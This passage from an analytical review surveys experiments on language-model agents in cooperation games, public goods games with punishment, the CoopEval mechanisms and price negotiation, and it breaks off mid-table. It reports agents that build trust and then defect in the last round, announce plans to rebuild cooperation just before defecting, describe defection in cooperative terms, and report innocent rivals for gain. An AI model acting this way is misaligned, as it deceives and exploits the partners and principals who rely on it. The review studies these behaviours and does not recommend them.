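Cooperation rates also predict little about bargaining. In one of the games, two players simultaneously demand shares of 100 tokens. Each gets what they demanded if the demands total 100 or less, and nothing otherwise. When models played each other, their average demands were between 32% and 51% regardless of their cooperation rates, and Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and toughness in bargaining are separate traits.

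That conclusion is tentative because only the 16 cheaper models played each other, which excluded every model that cooperates around 70% of the time. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41% of the tokens and OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests there may be a connection after all. Two players who each demand 40% leave 20% unclaimed, so an agent that answers defection firmly may still ask for too little.

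### Who rewards cooperation, and who rewards defection

Affonso also reports how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) calls the difference between these two rates a player's degree of reciprocity. The difference is zero both for a player that always cooperates and for one that always defects, so both rates need to be reported as well.

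The last two columns below use Affonso's rates and the usual payoffs to estimate what a partner would earn per round, on average, by always cooperating with the model or always defecting against it. The estimates are rough because the rates pool all ten cooperation games.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Partner earns by cooperating | Partner earns by defecting |
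|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 2.02 | 1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 1.94 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 1.52 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 |

Opus 4.6 and both Gemini 3 models have the profile of a competent cooperator, because a partner earns more than twice as much by cooperating with them as by defecting. GPT-5.4 has a weaker version of this profile. GPT-5 Nano is merely uncooperative. A partner can't gain much by exploiting it, but two copies of it would earn 1 point each per round when they could have earned 3 by cooperating.

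Llama 3.3 70B cooperates more often with opponents that have just defected than with those that have just cooperated, so, as Affonso points out, anyone who notices can exploit it. DeepSeek R1 has much the same weakness. It reciprocates to some extent, but it cooperates with defectors often enough that a partner who studied it would learn to defect.

No model in the study was consistently agreeable. Ministral 14B had the highest rate of cooperation after a defection, at 24.1%. In these games, models failed to return cooperation far more often than they tolerated defection.

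The overall figures are also not directly comparable, because the models faced different opponents. The nine frontier models played only against fixed programs, while the 16 cheaper models also played against each other, and many of those defect often. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's.

If Haiku 4.5 kept its own rates of cooperating after an opponent cooperates and after one defects, but faced the same mix of moves as Opus 4.6, it would cooperate about 51% of the time instead of 37%. Opus 4.6 cooperates 68% of the time, so nearly half the gap between the two models may come from differences in their opponents' moves. This correction could be too large, because programs that retaliate defect more against a player that defects. Still, it weakens Affonso's suggestion that Anthropic's training makes its more capable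 models more cooperative.

### What the forgiveness figure leaves out

Affonso calls the second of these rates forgiveness and uses it to separate "strict reciprocators" such as Opus 4.6 from "grudge-holders" such as Gemini 3 Pro. For frontier models, this distinction is based on very few moves, because each model played each program only once per game. Opus 4.6's 4.5% comes from 8 cooperative moves after 179 defections, and Gemini 3 Pro's 2.8% from 5 after 181. GPT-4.1 forgave even less often (1.5%) but is still listed among the reciprocators. Gemini 3 Flash's 0.3% is much more reliable because it comes from 1,875 defections.

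More seriously, the labels would class tit-for-tat, which scores zero, as a grudge-holder, although it resumes cooperating as soon as its partner does. A true grudge-holder plays "grim trigger", which cooperates until the first defection and then defects for the rest of the game. The two strategies differ only in how they treat a partner that has defected and then returned to cooperating. Affonso's pooled rates can't show this difference, but Akata and colleagues' program tests for it directly.

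It matters whether a model plays tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Suppose a tit-for-tat player defects by mistake in the second round of ten, and its partner plays grim trigger. The tit-for-tat player cooperates in the third round and gets nothing, and then both players defect for the rest of the game.

An agent may also fail to return cooperation because it has misjudged its partner. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* describes this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which played thirty-round games without knowing when they would end. Once it was confident that its partner was an unconditional cooperator, it defected permanently. Against tit-for-tat, its final judgment of its partner was wrong in almost half of the rounds. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had identified the partner correctly earlier in its reasoning but then changed its answer.

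As mutual defections piled up, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a constant defector. This was sometimes reasonable, because its prompt held only the last ten rounds, and ten rounds of mutual defection look the same with either opponent. But the model can find out which one it faces by cooperating once, which loses only 1 point. If the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, it cooperates in the next round, and continued cooperation then earns the model 2 points more per round than mutual defection did.

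Agents' statements about repairing trust are a poor substitute for observing their moves. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), agents could apologise and offer compensation after a defection, but announcements that they meant to rebuild cooperation often came just before another defection. A Mistral model sometimes described the defecting option in cooperative terms. The researchers couldn't tell whether it was trying to persuade its partner, had misread the payoffs, or had written one thing and done another.

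### Recognising a strategy from ten moves

Researchers can also check which known strategy a record of play most resembles, instead of calculating rates. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on artificial games between four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift. With 5% of the moves flipped at random, the network classified strategies correctly about 94% of the time. The researchers then applied it to ten-round games between language models and kept only the classifications it made with more than 90% confidence.

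"Always cooperate" made up 31.7% of the labels for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 26.4% for GPT-4o and 26.1% for Mistral Large. These shares are a poor measure of agreeableness, because ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit "always cooperate", "tit-for-tat" and "win-stay, lose-shift" equally well. The researchers gave such games every label that fitted, so a high share for "always cooperate" may mean only that the model's opponents rarely defected.

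Other results are even less reliable. According to the results section, Llama 3.1 405B's most common strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, at 46.5%, but according to the conclusion, the model often defaults to constant defection. The language with the most constant defection is Arabic in the main text but English in the appendix. The framework also gives agents a cooperative or selfish personality by default, so the strategy labels partly reflect the prompts. The method would be more useful with longer games and opponents that defect on purpose, so that different strategies lead to different moves.

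### The last round

Affonso's prompts told the models how many rounds there would be. A final-round test means little without that information. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* withdraws an earlier comparison because the models had kept cooperating through round 15 without being told it was the last round.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
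| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |

Affonso interprets the Gemini pattern as strategic cooperation, in which a model builds trust while trust is useful and exploits it at the end. Good evidence supports this interpretation. Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round of all 61 of its games, and its written reasoning shifted at that point from trust and reputation to strategy and defection.

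The interpretation of Opus 4.6 is less certain. Affonso suggests that the model values cooperation for its own sake, and its reasoning does mention fairness and mutual benefit up to the end. But a model that followed a tit-for-tat rule without considering the effect of the last round would make the same moves. Affonso concedes that the design can't rule this out.

Weaker models can cooperate in the last round because they lack foresight. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters made its usual contribution to the group even in a round announced as the last. The model responded to the type of game, contributing more when there was no fixed end, but it did not reason backwards from the final round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits neither of Affonso's descriptions, because its cooperation roughly halved in the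 last round.

More recent evidence makes it unlikely that the newer models' choices come from simple confusion about payoffs. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran twenty-round games with Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. The models' last-round behaviour again ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection. In a control game where cooperating was best for each player whatever the other did, the models cooperated almost uniformly. A model that always cooperates would pass that control too, but these models also adjusted to their opponents' strategies. To find out whether Claude's last-round cooperation reflects a value, researchers could ask it beforehand which move would earn more and see whether it cooperates after answering correctly.

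Affonso says that only the first kind of cooperation is "robust to endgame exploitation". That is true for the model's partner, who can count on fair treatment to the end, but not for the model's principal. With the usual payoffs, cooperating in the last round gives up 2 points against a partner that cooperates and 1 point against a partner that defects. The loss is small and can't grow, because no rounds follow. Nobody has measured how often Opus 4.6 would take this loss in these games, since none of Affonso's thirteen Prisoner's Dilemma programs cooperates for nine rounds and then defects.

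Gemini 3 Pro leaves a willing partner exposed, as GPT-5 does when it defects in the last round. The principal's gain depends on the partner not expecting the defection. Two Gemini 3 Pro agents would both defect, and a partner who knew the habit would have reason to defect in the ninth round, before Gemini did.

### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

A model can reliably return cooperation and still fail to detect when cooperation no longer has any benefit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the group that developed the strategy classifier, tested this in a six-player game. Each player started with 40 units and contributed 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, a catastrophe wiped out everyone's remaining units with a known probability *p*.

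Paying a fair share of 20 leaves each player with 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, so the whole group does better by paying nothing whenever *p* is below one-half. At zero risk, any payment is wasted. The table gives each model's average payment at zero risk when six copies played together, first with the ordinary prompt and then with a neutrally worded one stating that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The last column shows what the model paid after the target was out of reach when it played with five scripted partners that never contributed.

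| Model | Zero risk | Zero risk, told to care only about own payoff | Paid after the target was out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 11.1 |

At every risk above zero, all the models except Grok 4.20 paid about the fair share, and Grok 4.20 paid far more. A very cautious player might insure itself even against a 10% risk, but neither caution nor concern for the others can explain paying at zero risk, where the payments didn't help the others. Obedience might explain it, because the ordinary prompt said that the group "must" reach the target and never stated the player's goal. Neutral wording alone made little difference, but when the prompt also stated the goal, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped paying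 at zero risk.

Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted its payments to the size of the risk, paying 7.7 units when the risk was 10% and 20.1 when it was 90%. Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Luna mostly answered correctly when asked separately which choice had the higher average payoff, and they changed their answers as the risk changed. But when they played under the ordinary prompt, they paid the same amount whatever the risk, so the problem was not a lack of knowledge.

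The models did respond to one another, so the study's title is a little too sweeping. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of scripted partner explained 69 to 92% of the variation in payments. Some responses were perverse, however. Qwen3-235B paid far more when its partners paid nothing (about 30 units) than it did among copies of itself. Bad arithmetic may explain part of this, as the prompt didn't display the running total. Grok 4.20 also kept paying long after generous partners had secured the target.

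Qwen3-235B also tended to defect in the last round, which was ruinous in this game. It usually paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing. If the risk is 90% and the other five players pay their last shares, Qwen keeps 20 units for certain by paying too. If it withholds, it has 22 units but a 90% chance of losing them all, which leaves it with 2.2 on average. In self-play it withheld just as often when its payment was needed as when it wasn't, so it was defecting without the calculation that can justify last-round defection.

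One such player could make a group miss its target. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because the Gemini agents contributed exactly their fair shares and left no surplus to cover a shortfall. Groups of Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 agents still succeeded with the same partner because they contributed more than they needed to. A single Grok 4.20 agent could even bring a group with five Qwen3-235B agents to the target in most games. Grok's extra contributions left it with lower earnings than whichever model it played with.

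## Punishment, reputation and agreements in groups

In the catastrophe game, a single Qwen3-235B agent could make a group fail because the other players had no way to make it contribute its share. In a two-player game, an agent can respond to defection by withholding its own cooperation, but in a group, doing so also hurts the members who cooperated.

Economists study this problem with the *public goods game*. Each of *N* players starts with *e* points and puts some amount *c* into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor *α*, and everyone gets an equal share of it whatever they put in. A player therefore earns

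*e* − *c* + *α* × (total contributions) / *N*

The game is a social dilemma when *α* lies between 1 and *N*. Suppose four players have 20 points each and *α* is 1.6. Each point contributed returns 0.4 points to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 points, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player withholds everything while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 44 points and the others with 24 each.

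If one contributor retaliates by withholding in the next round, the free rider loses 8 points, but so does each of the other two contributors, who may then retaliate too. In experiments with people, contributions typically start near half the endowment and then decline.

### Who pays for punishment

*Costly punishment* lets players punish only the free rider. After seeing what everyone contributed, a player can, for example, spend 1 point to take 3 points from someone else. In the example, the free rider gains 12 points by withholding (44 instead of 32), so the others have to take away more than 12 to make withholding unprofitable. The table shows the result if each punisher spends 2 points.

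| Contributors who punish | Free rider ends with | Each punisher | Each contributor who doesn't punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | – | 24 |
| One | 38 | 22 | 24 |
| Two | 32 | 22 | 24 |
| Three | 26 | 22 | – |

All three must punish for the free rider to end up with less than the 32 points it would have earned by contributing. A *second-order free rider* contributes to the pool but leaves the punishing to others. If one of the three does this, the free rider loses nothing by not contributing, unless the other two spend 3 points each on punishment.

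An agent that always cooperates and never punishes would look like an ideal member if we counted only contributions, but it weakens the group's defences against defectors. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) models populations of defectors, plain cooperators and punishers. Punishers contribute and also give up some of their own payoff to fine every defector in their group, so they earn less than plain cooperators while there are defectors to fine. Once the defectors are gone, the two types earn the same, so plain cooperators can slowly replace the punishers, after which defection becomes profitable again.

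Axelrod's remedy was the *metanorm*, a rule that players also punish those who fail to punish. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports that language model agents can evolve metanorms too.

### A choice between two institutions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would choose to join a group with sanctions and spend tokens on them. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a shared pool, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. At the start of each round, every agent joined an institution either with or without sanctions, and shared a pool only with its fellow members. Agents in the sanctioning institution could then spend up to 20 further tokens on punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and each token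 spent on reward gave the target 1. Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if everyone free-rode. The agents got new identity numbers every round, so they couldn't build reputations or pursue grudges.

The comparison with people comes from the earlier human experiment on which the researchers based their design.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Joined sanctioning institution | Punishments per reward | Tokens earned per round |
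|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
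| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became more cooperative over time. o1-mini contributed less and less and abandoned the sanctioning institution. o3-mini at its low and medium reasoning settings kept to a fixed contribution, often 10 tokens, whatever the results. o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting swung between cooperating and defecting, though the researchers could afford only one run of each.

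Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini differ most. Llama's agents nearly always chose the institution with sanctions, and in their written reasons they mentioned the project's total earnings and the chance to influence others. o1-mini's agents chose sanctions in 28% of cases and contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69%. One o1-mini agent wrote that the institution without sanctions had no means of enforcing cooperation, so its best strategy was to free-ride. Others often wrote that they wanted to avoid risk or complexity.

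People punished more than they rewarded, but no model did. Rewards can also enforce a rule if they go only to contributors, but they cost more than punishment. In a group of seven, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by withholding all of its own. To cancel that gain, the others have to spend 6 tokens on punishing the agent or offer it 16 in rewards for contributing. They must also keep paying the rewards, whereas a threat of punishment costs nothing as long as everyone contributes.

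A punishment destroys four tokens, whereas a reward only moves one from one agent to another. Given its contributions, Llama would have earned about 51 tokens a round if it had never punished. It earned less, which implies that each agent spent roughly one token a round on punishment, even though every agent in its groups contributed more than 5 tokens. GPT-4o contributed less than Llama but hardly punished, and it earned the most.

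Punishment may have been rare partly because every group consisted of copies of one model, leaving no one to punish. For the same reason, the study can't show whether Llama's agents would have defended their pool against a determined free rider. They may also have kept contributing for reasons other than sanctions. In single runs with altered rules, Llama contributed about 94% of its tokens both when a punishment took only 1 token from its target and when the pool grew by a factor of only 1.2. However, the model doesn't cooperate in every setting, since it seldom returned cooperation in Affonso's games.

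The study's title attributes the free-riding to reasoning, but all the reasoning models came from two OpenAI families, o1 and o3-mini, so something else in their training may explain the difference.

### Whom models punish

Other experiments suggest that models punish readily but choose their targets poorly. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), open-weight models played the four-player game described above and could spend up to 10 points punishing each target. The typical model punished in 97% of its runs. Yet final contributions fell in four of nine models, with the largest falls where agents spent the most on punishment.

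*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* found no gain in cooperation from punishment among Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models often punished the players who had contributed most, and only the largest model leaned towards punishing low contributors. Punishing contributors is worse than not punishing at all, because it lowers the payoff from contributing. A test of enforcement therefore has to record whom agents punish as well as how much they spend on it.

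Models may also punish for reasons other than deterrence. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) uses a one-shot test in which a model has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back. The model can then spend 6 points to remove 30 of the partner's. Because the two won't meet again, a model that maximizes only its own points should decline. In *Outraged AI* (2025), the model watches one player divide 30 points with another and can spend up to 9 points, depending on the trial, to punish an unfair division. The researchers conclude that language models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness. An agent that punishes regardless of cost is hard to exploit, but it can waste its principal's money.

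Reputation gives agents a further reason to punish. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) reports that simulated agents, like people, entrusted more money to a player who had punished unfairness. The agents punished 16 percentage points less often when nobody would learn of it. A group can therefore reduce second-order free-riding, in which members leave the punishing to others, by making punishment visible.

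Agents may abuse punishment if they give up too little to use it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents compete for a limited total reward and can report one another for breaking rules. In the simplest version, any reported agent loses all its later rewards. This removes the second-order problem because agents gain from reporting rivals, but they gain just as much when the rival is innocent.

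### Four mechanisms in CoopEval

Groups can also change the game so that cooperation pays. *CoopEval*, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, compares four ways of doing so in four dilemmas:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 points each and mutual defection 1. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner nothing.
- In a three-player public goods game, everyone earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
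- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Each wants to undercut the other, which drives both down to 2.
- In a trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

Under *Repetition*, the same players stay together, and each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Under *Reputation*, players get new partners every round and see those partners' recent records. In a fuller version, they also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved.

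Under *mediation*, players can let a mediator with a public plan decide for them. In a good plan, the mediator cooperates on everyone's behalf if all players delegate, and otherwise defects on behalf of those who delegated. Delegating is then safe, because a player who refuses can't exploit the others.

*Contracts* transfer points between players depending on their actions. In the public goods game, a player gains 0.5 points by withholding. If a contract makes anyone who withholds give 0.3 points to each of the other two players, withholding leaves that player 0.1 points worse off. No points are transferred when everyone contributes. The models drafted the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them, and a contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

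The researchers prove that mediation or contracts can sustain cooperation among selfish, rational players. Repetition and the fuller reputation system can also sustain it if future rounds are likely enough. Six models played in every combination, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two. In the table, 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from full cooperation. A model can score above 1 by exploiting others or collecting payments from them.

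| | No mechanism | Repetition | Fuller reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
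| **Average** | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| **Average after replicator dynamics** | 0.02 | 0.99 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Replicator dynamics, which give better-scoring models a growing share of the population, raised payoffs almost to the level of full cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts. Payoffs rose because models that often failed to cooperate became rarer and the remaining ones met better partners, not because any model learned. Without any of these mechanisms, the same selection pressure drove out the more cooperative models and left nearly all models defecting.

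Selection also showed that some models had scored well because of others' mistakes. In one public goods run with contracts, Qwen3-30B scored second-best in the original mix of models and second-worst by the end. A company that picks an agent for its performance among a mix of models could overrate it for the same reason.

### Why reputation worked badly

A record that lists only an agent's own moves can be misleading because it doesn't show how the agent's opponents had behaved. If an agent defected last round against a known defector, it was refusing to be exploited and still deserves cooperation, but others who see only its moves may mistake it for a defector. An agent that always cooperates keeps a clean record and leaves other agents to take the risk of refusing defectors.

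The fuller system supplies the missing information, but the models did worse with it, averaging 0.23 against 0.32 with the simple record. Tewolde and colleagues note that people also tend to judge reputations by simple rules. Under both versions, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, so a good record did not benefit an agent. They did react to bad records, defecting 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected.

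Some of this may come from trouble with long records, since shorter histories improved cooperation. But that wouldn't explain why cooperation also tended to rise when future rounds became less likely, even though a good reputation is then worth less.

### GPT-4o's losses and Claude's generosity

GPT-4o made the most cooperative moves of any model in the one-shot games. It cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it withheld its contribution about 80% of the time. The other models nearly always defected.

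In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates half the time against one who always defects averages 0.5 points, half of what defecting would earn, while the opponent averages 2. GPT-4o averaged 0.72, helped by games against itself, but its average fell to 0.47 when replicator dynamics filled the population with defectors.

Goodwill doesn't seem to explain these losses. Players could choose probabilities instead of a single move, and GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was best whatever the others did, then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability helps in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit a pattern, but not in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting earns more even if the opponent expects it. GPT-4o also often failed to delegate to a mediator when delegating was its best choice.

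Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. In the public goods game with contracts, it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than each player gets when everyone cooperates. Contracts can't create points, so other players probably gained much of what Claude lost.

This is the closest that *CoopEval* comes to showing exploited agreeableness, but the evidence is weak. Claude's average in the public goods game varied widely across the three repetitions. Under contracts, it did better than the average model in the other three dilemmas, and its overall score would have been about 0.85 instead of 0.56 without the public goods game. In the trust game, 83% of the contracts Claude proposed made cooperation stable, compared with 50 to 67% for the other models. Its losses mostly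 disappeared as GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which sometimes defected, became rarer. Claude could evidently design a sound agreement, but it still needs testing with partners who propose bad ones.

### What a one-shot defection shows

*CoopEval* instructed every model to maximise its own total points. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma or public goods game, defecting is the correct way to follow that instruction, so it does not show that a model is unable to cooperate.

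The same models cooperated when the rules made cooperation profitable. GPT-5.2 scored 0.14 without a mechanism and 0.83 with contracts. Concern for their own payoff was among the most common reasons models gave for cooperating under the mechanisms, so a selfish goal can lead to either cooperation or defection. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning and Qwen3-30B also defected in the one-shot games, which makes it harder to attribute defection to reasoning.

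The repeated public goods game provides better evidence of a weakness. The models achieved only a third of the possible gain there, compared with 77% in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often withheld contributions in the first round, before they had seen anyone else do so. This needn't be a miscalculation, since a selfish player who expects everyone else to withhold should do the same, but it leaves the group worse off when the other players are willing to contribute.

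Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, so their results are better evidence of the models' inclinations. Even without a goal, o1-mini pursued its own payoff. However, *In Search of Machine Normativity* points out that their prompt named the public goods game, which a model is likely to recognise. It also criticises experiments in which the researchers supply both the goal and the structure of the world. In practice, by contrast, a company might tell a purchasing agent to "get a good deal" while the agent also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent, with no score attached to either aim.

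### Rules that agents make for themselves

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) removed the payoff table. Their agents played villagers who fished from a shared lake and had to eat a fixed amount each round. They chose how hard to fish and could give up some of their own payoff to reduce another villager's. They also proposed rules in plain language and voted on which to adopt. A run ended when the fish ran out, a villager starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

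The researchers removed features one at a time with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Groups that could neither vote on a rule nor learn from more successful neighbours lasted 16 rounds on average. Groups that could only learn from neighbours lasted 18 rounds, and those that could only vote lasted 27. Voting helped most when the villagers started with selfish instructions, extending survival to 38 rounds. It did little for GPT-4o, whose groups lasted 17 rounds with voting alone, compared with 32 for the other two models.

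The study offers less evidence on punishment. In simulations with simple rule-based agents, fish stocks collapsed faster after the researchers switched punishment off. But their listed cost of punishing is zero, so those agents faced no second-order problem. In the language model groups, the researchers tested removing voting and learning but not punishment, so its effect there is unknown.

Restraint can go too far in the language model groups. When fish were plentiful, villagers instructed to be altruistic sometimes caught too little and starved. Groups of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o lasted about 30 rounds in these conditions, while DeepSeek-R1 often reached the limit of 50. The agents' rules may partly explain the difference. By the end of a sample run, GPT-4o's villagers had agreed to keep their effort at "0.6 or lower", which permits any amount of underfishing. DeepSeek-R1's villagers had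 set a range of 0.6 to 0.65, with penalties for leaving it and support from richer villagers for those close to starving.

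## Negotiating for mutual gain without giving it away

In the dilemmas above, each player chose from a short list of moves and usually knew the payoffs. A negotiator often doesn't know whether any deal would benefit both sides, and has to find out by making offers. An agreeable negotiator may concede too much or accept a deal it should have refused.

### One price, then two issues

Suppose someone selling a used laptop will accept no less than $600. That is the seller's *reservation price*, the least a seller will accept or the most a buyer will pay. If the buyer's reservation price is $900, any price between $600 and $900 benefits both. This range is the *zone of possible agreement*, and its width, $300, is the total gain, or surplus, that the two sides divide. At $700, the buyer gains $200 and the seller $100, so their *surplus shares* are 67% and 33%.

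A reservation price depends on what a party can do if the talks fail. If a shop nearby sells the same laptop for $750, the buyer has no reason to pay more here, and the zone of possible agreement shrinks to $150.

If the buyer could pay at most $550, no price would benefit both sides. In a sale at $540, the buyer would gain $10 and the seller would lose $60, so the seller should walk away. An agent that treats every agreement as a success will sometimes accept such a deal, so closing more deals is a good sign only when both sides can gain from them.

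When the only issue is price, each dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. With two issues, both sides can gain if they care about the issues to different degrees. Suppose an office is ordering desks from a supplier whose standard terms are delivery in a month and payment three months later. Fast delivery would be worth $800 to the office and cost the supplier $200. Payment on delivery would be worth $800 to the supplier and cost the office $200. The table shows each side's gain compared with the standard terms, assuming half a change has half the effect.

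| Agreement | Office | Supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both issues | $300 | $300 | $600 |
| Fast delivery in return for payment on delivery | $600 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Payment on delivery, with nothing in return | −$200 | $800 | $600 |

Meeting halfway on payment and delivery gives up half of the possible gain, even though it looks fair. The office does better by giving way completely on payment in exchange for fast delivery. If it gives way on payment without asking for anything in return, it ends up worse off than under the standard terms, and the total gain is no larger than from meeting halfway.

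### Fifteen thousand negotiations over price

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2025 haggle over goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings. The seller posted an opening price, and the two sides then took turns for up to ten rounds. Each agent knew its own reservation price but not the other's. Agents sent binding offers separately from their chat messages, so it was always clear whether a price was an offer.

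Each of the five models played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items. A zone of possible agreement existed for 400 of the items but not for the other 200. The prompt forbade deals at a loss and advised agents to open aggressively and concede in shrinking steps, so the results show how well the models bargain under instruction more than how they are inclined to bargain.

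Surplus shares in the table are averages over completed deals, and deal rates cover only negotiations where a deal could benefit both sides. DeepSeek-V3's deal rates come from dividing the researchers' combined score for each role by its surplus share in that role. The last column shows how often each model, as seller, accepted less than its reservation price in the 1,000 negotiations where no deal could benefit both sides.

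| Model | Share as buyer | Deals as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as seller | Sales at a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94% | 49.6% | 92% | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% | 19 |

Sellers generally did better than buyers, probably because they named the first price. When o3 bargained with itself, the seller took 67.7% of the surplus, but two copies of DeepSeek-V3 split it almost evenly.

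o3 had both the largest shares and the highest deal rates, despite bargaining hard at the start. As a seller, it opened at 3.04 times its reservation price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up an average of 55% of its remaining margin per round. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly, at 43%, and closed the fewest deals of any seller.

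The combination of a high opening and fast concessions is less generous than it sounds. Suppose two sellers with a reservation price of $100 concede at these average rates in every round:

| | Opening price | After one concession | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
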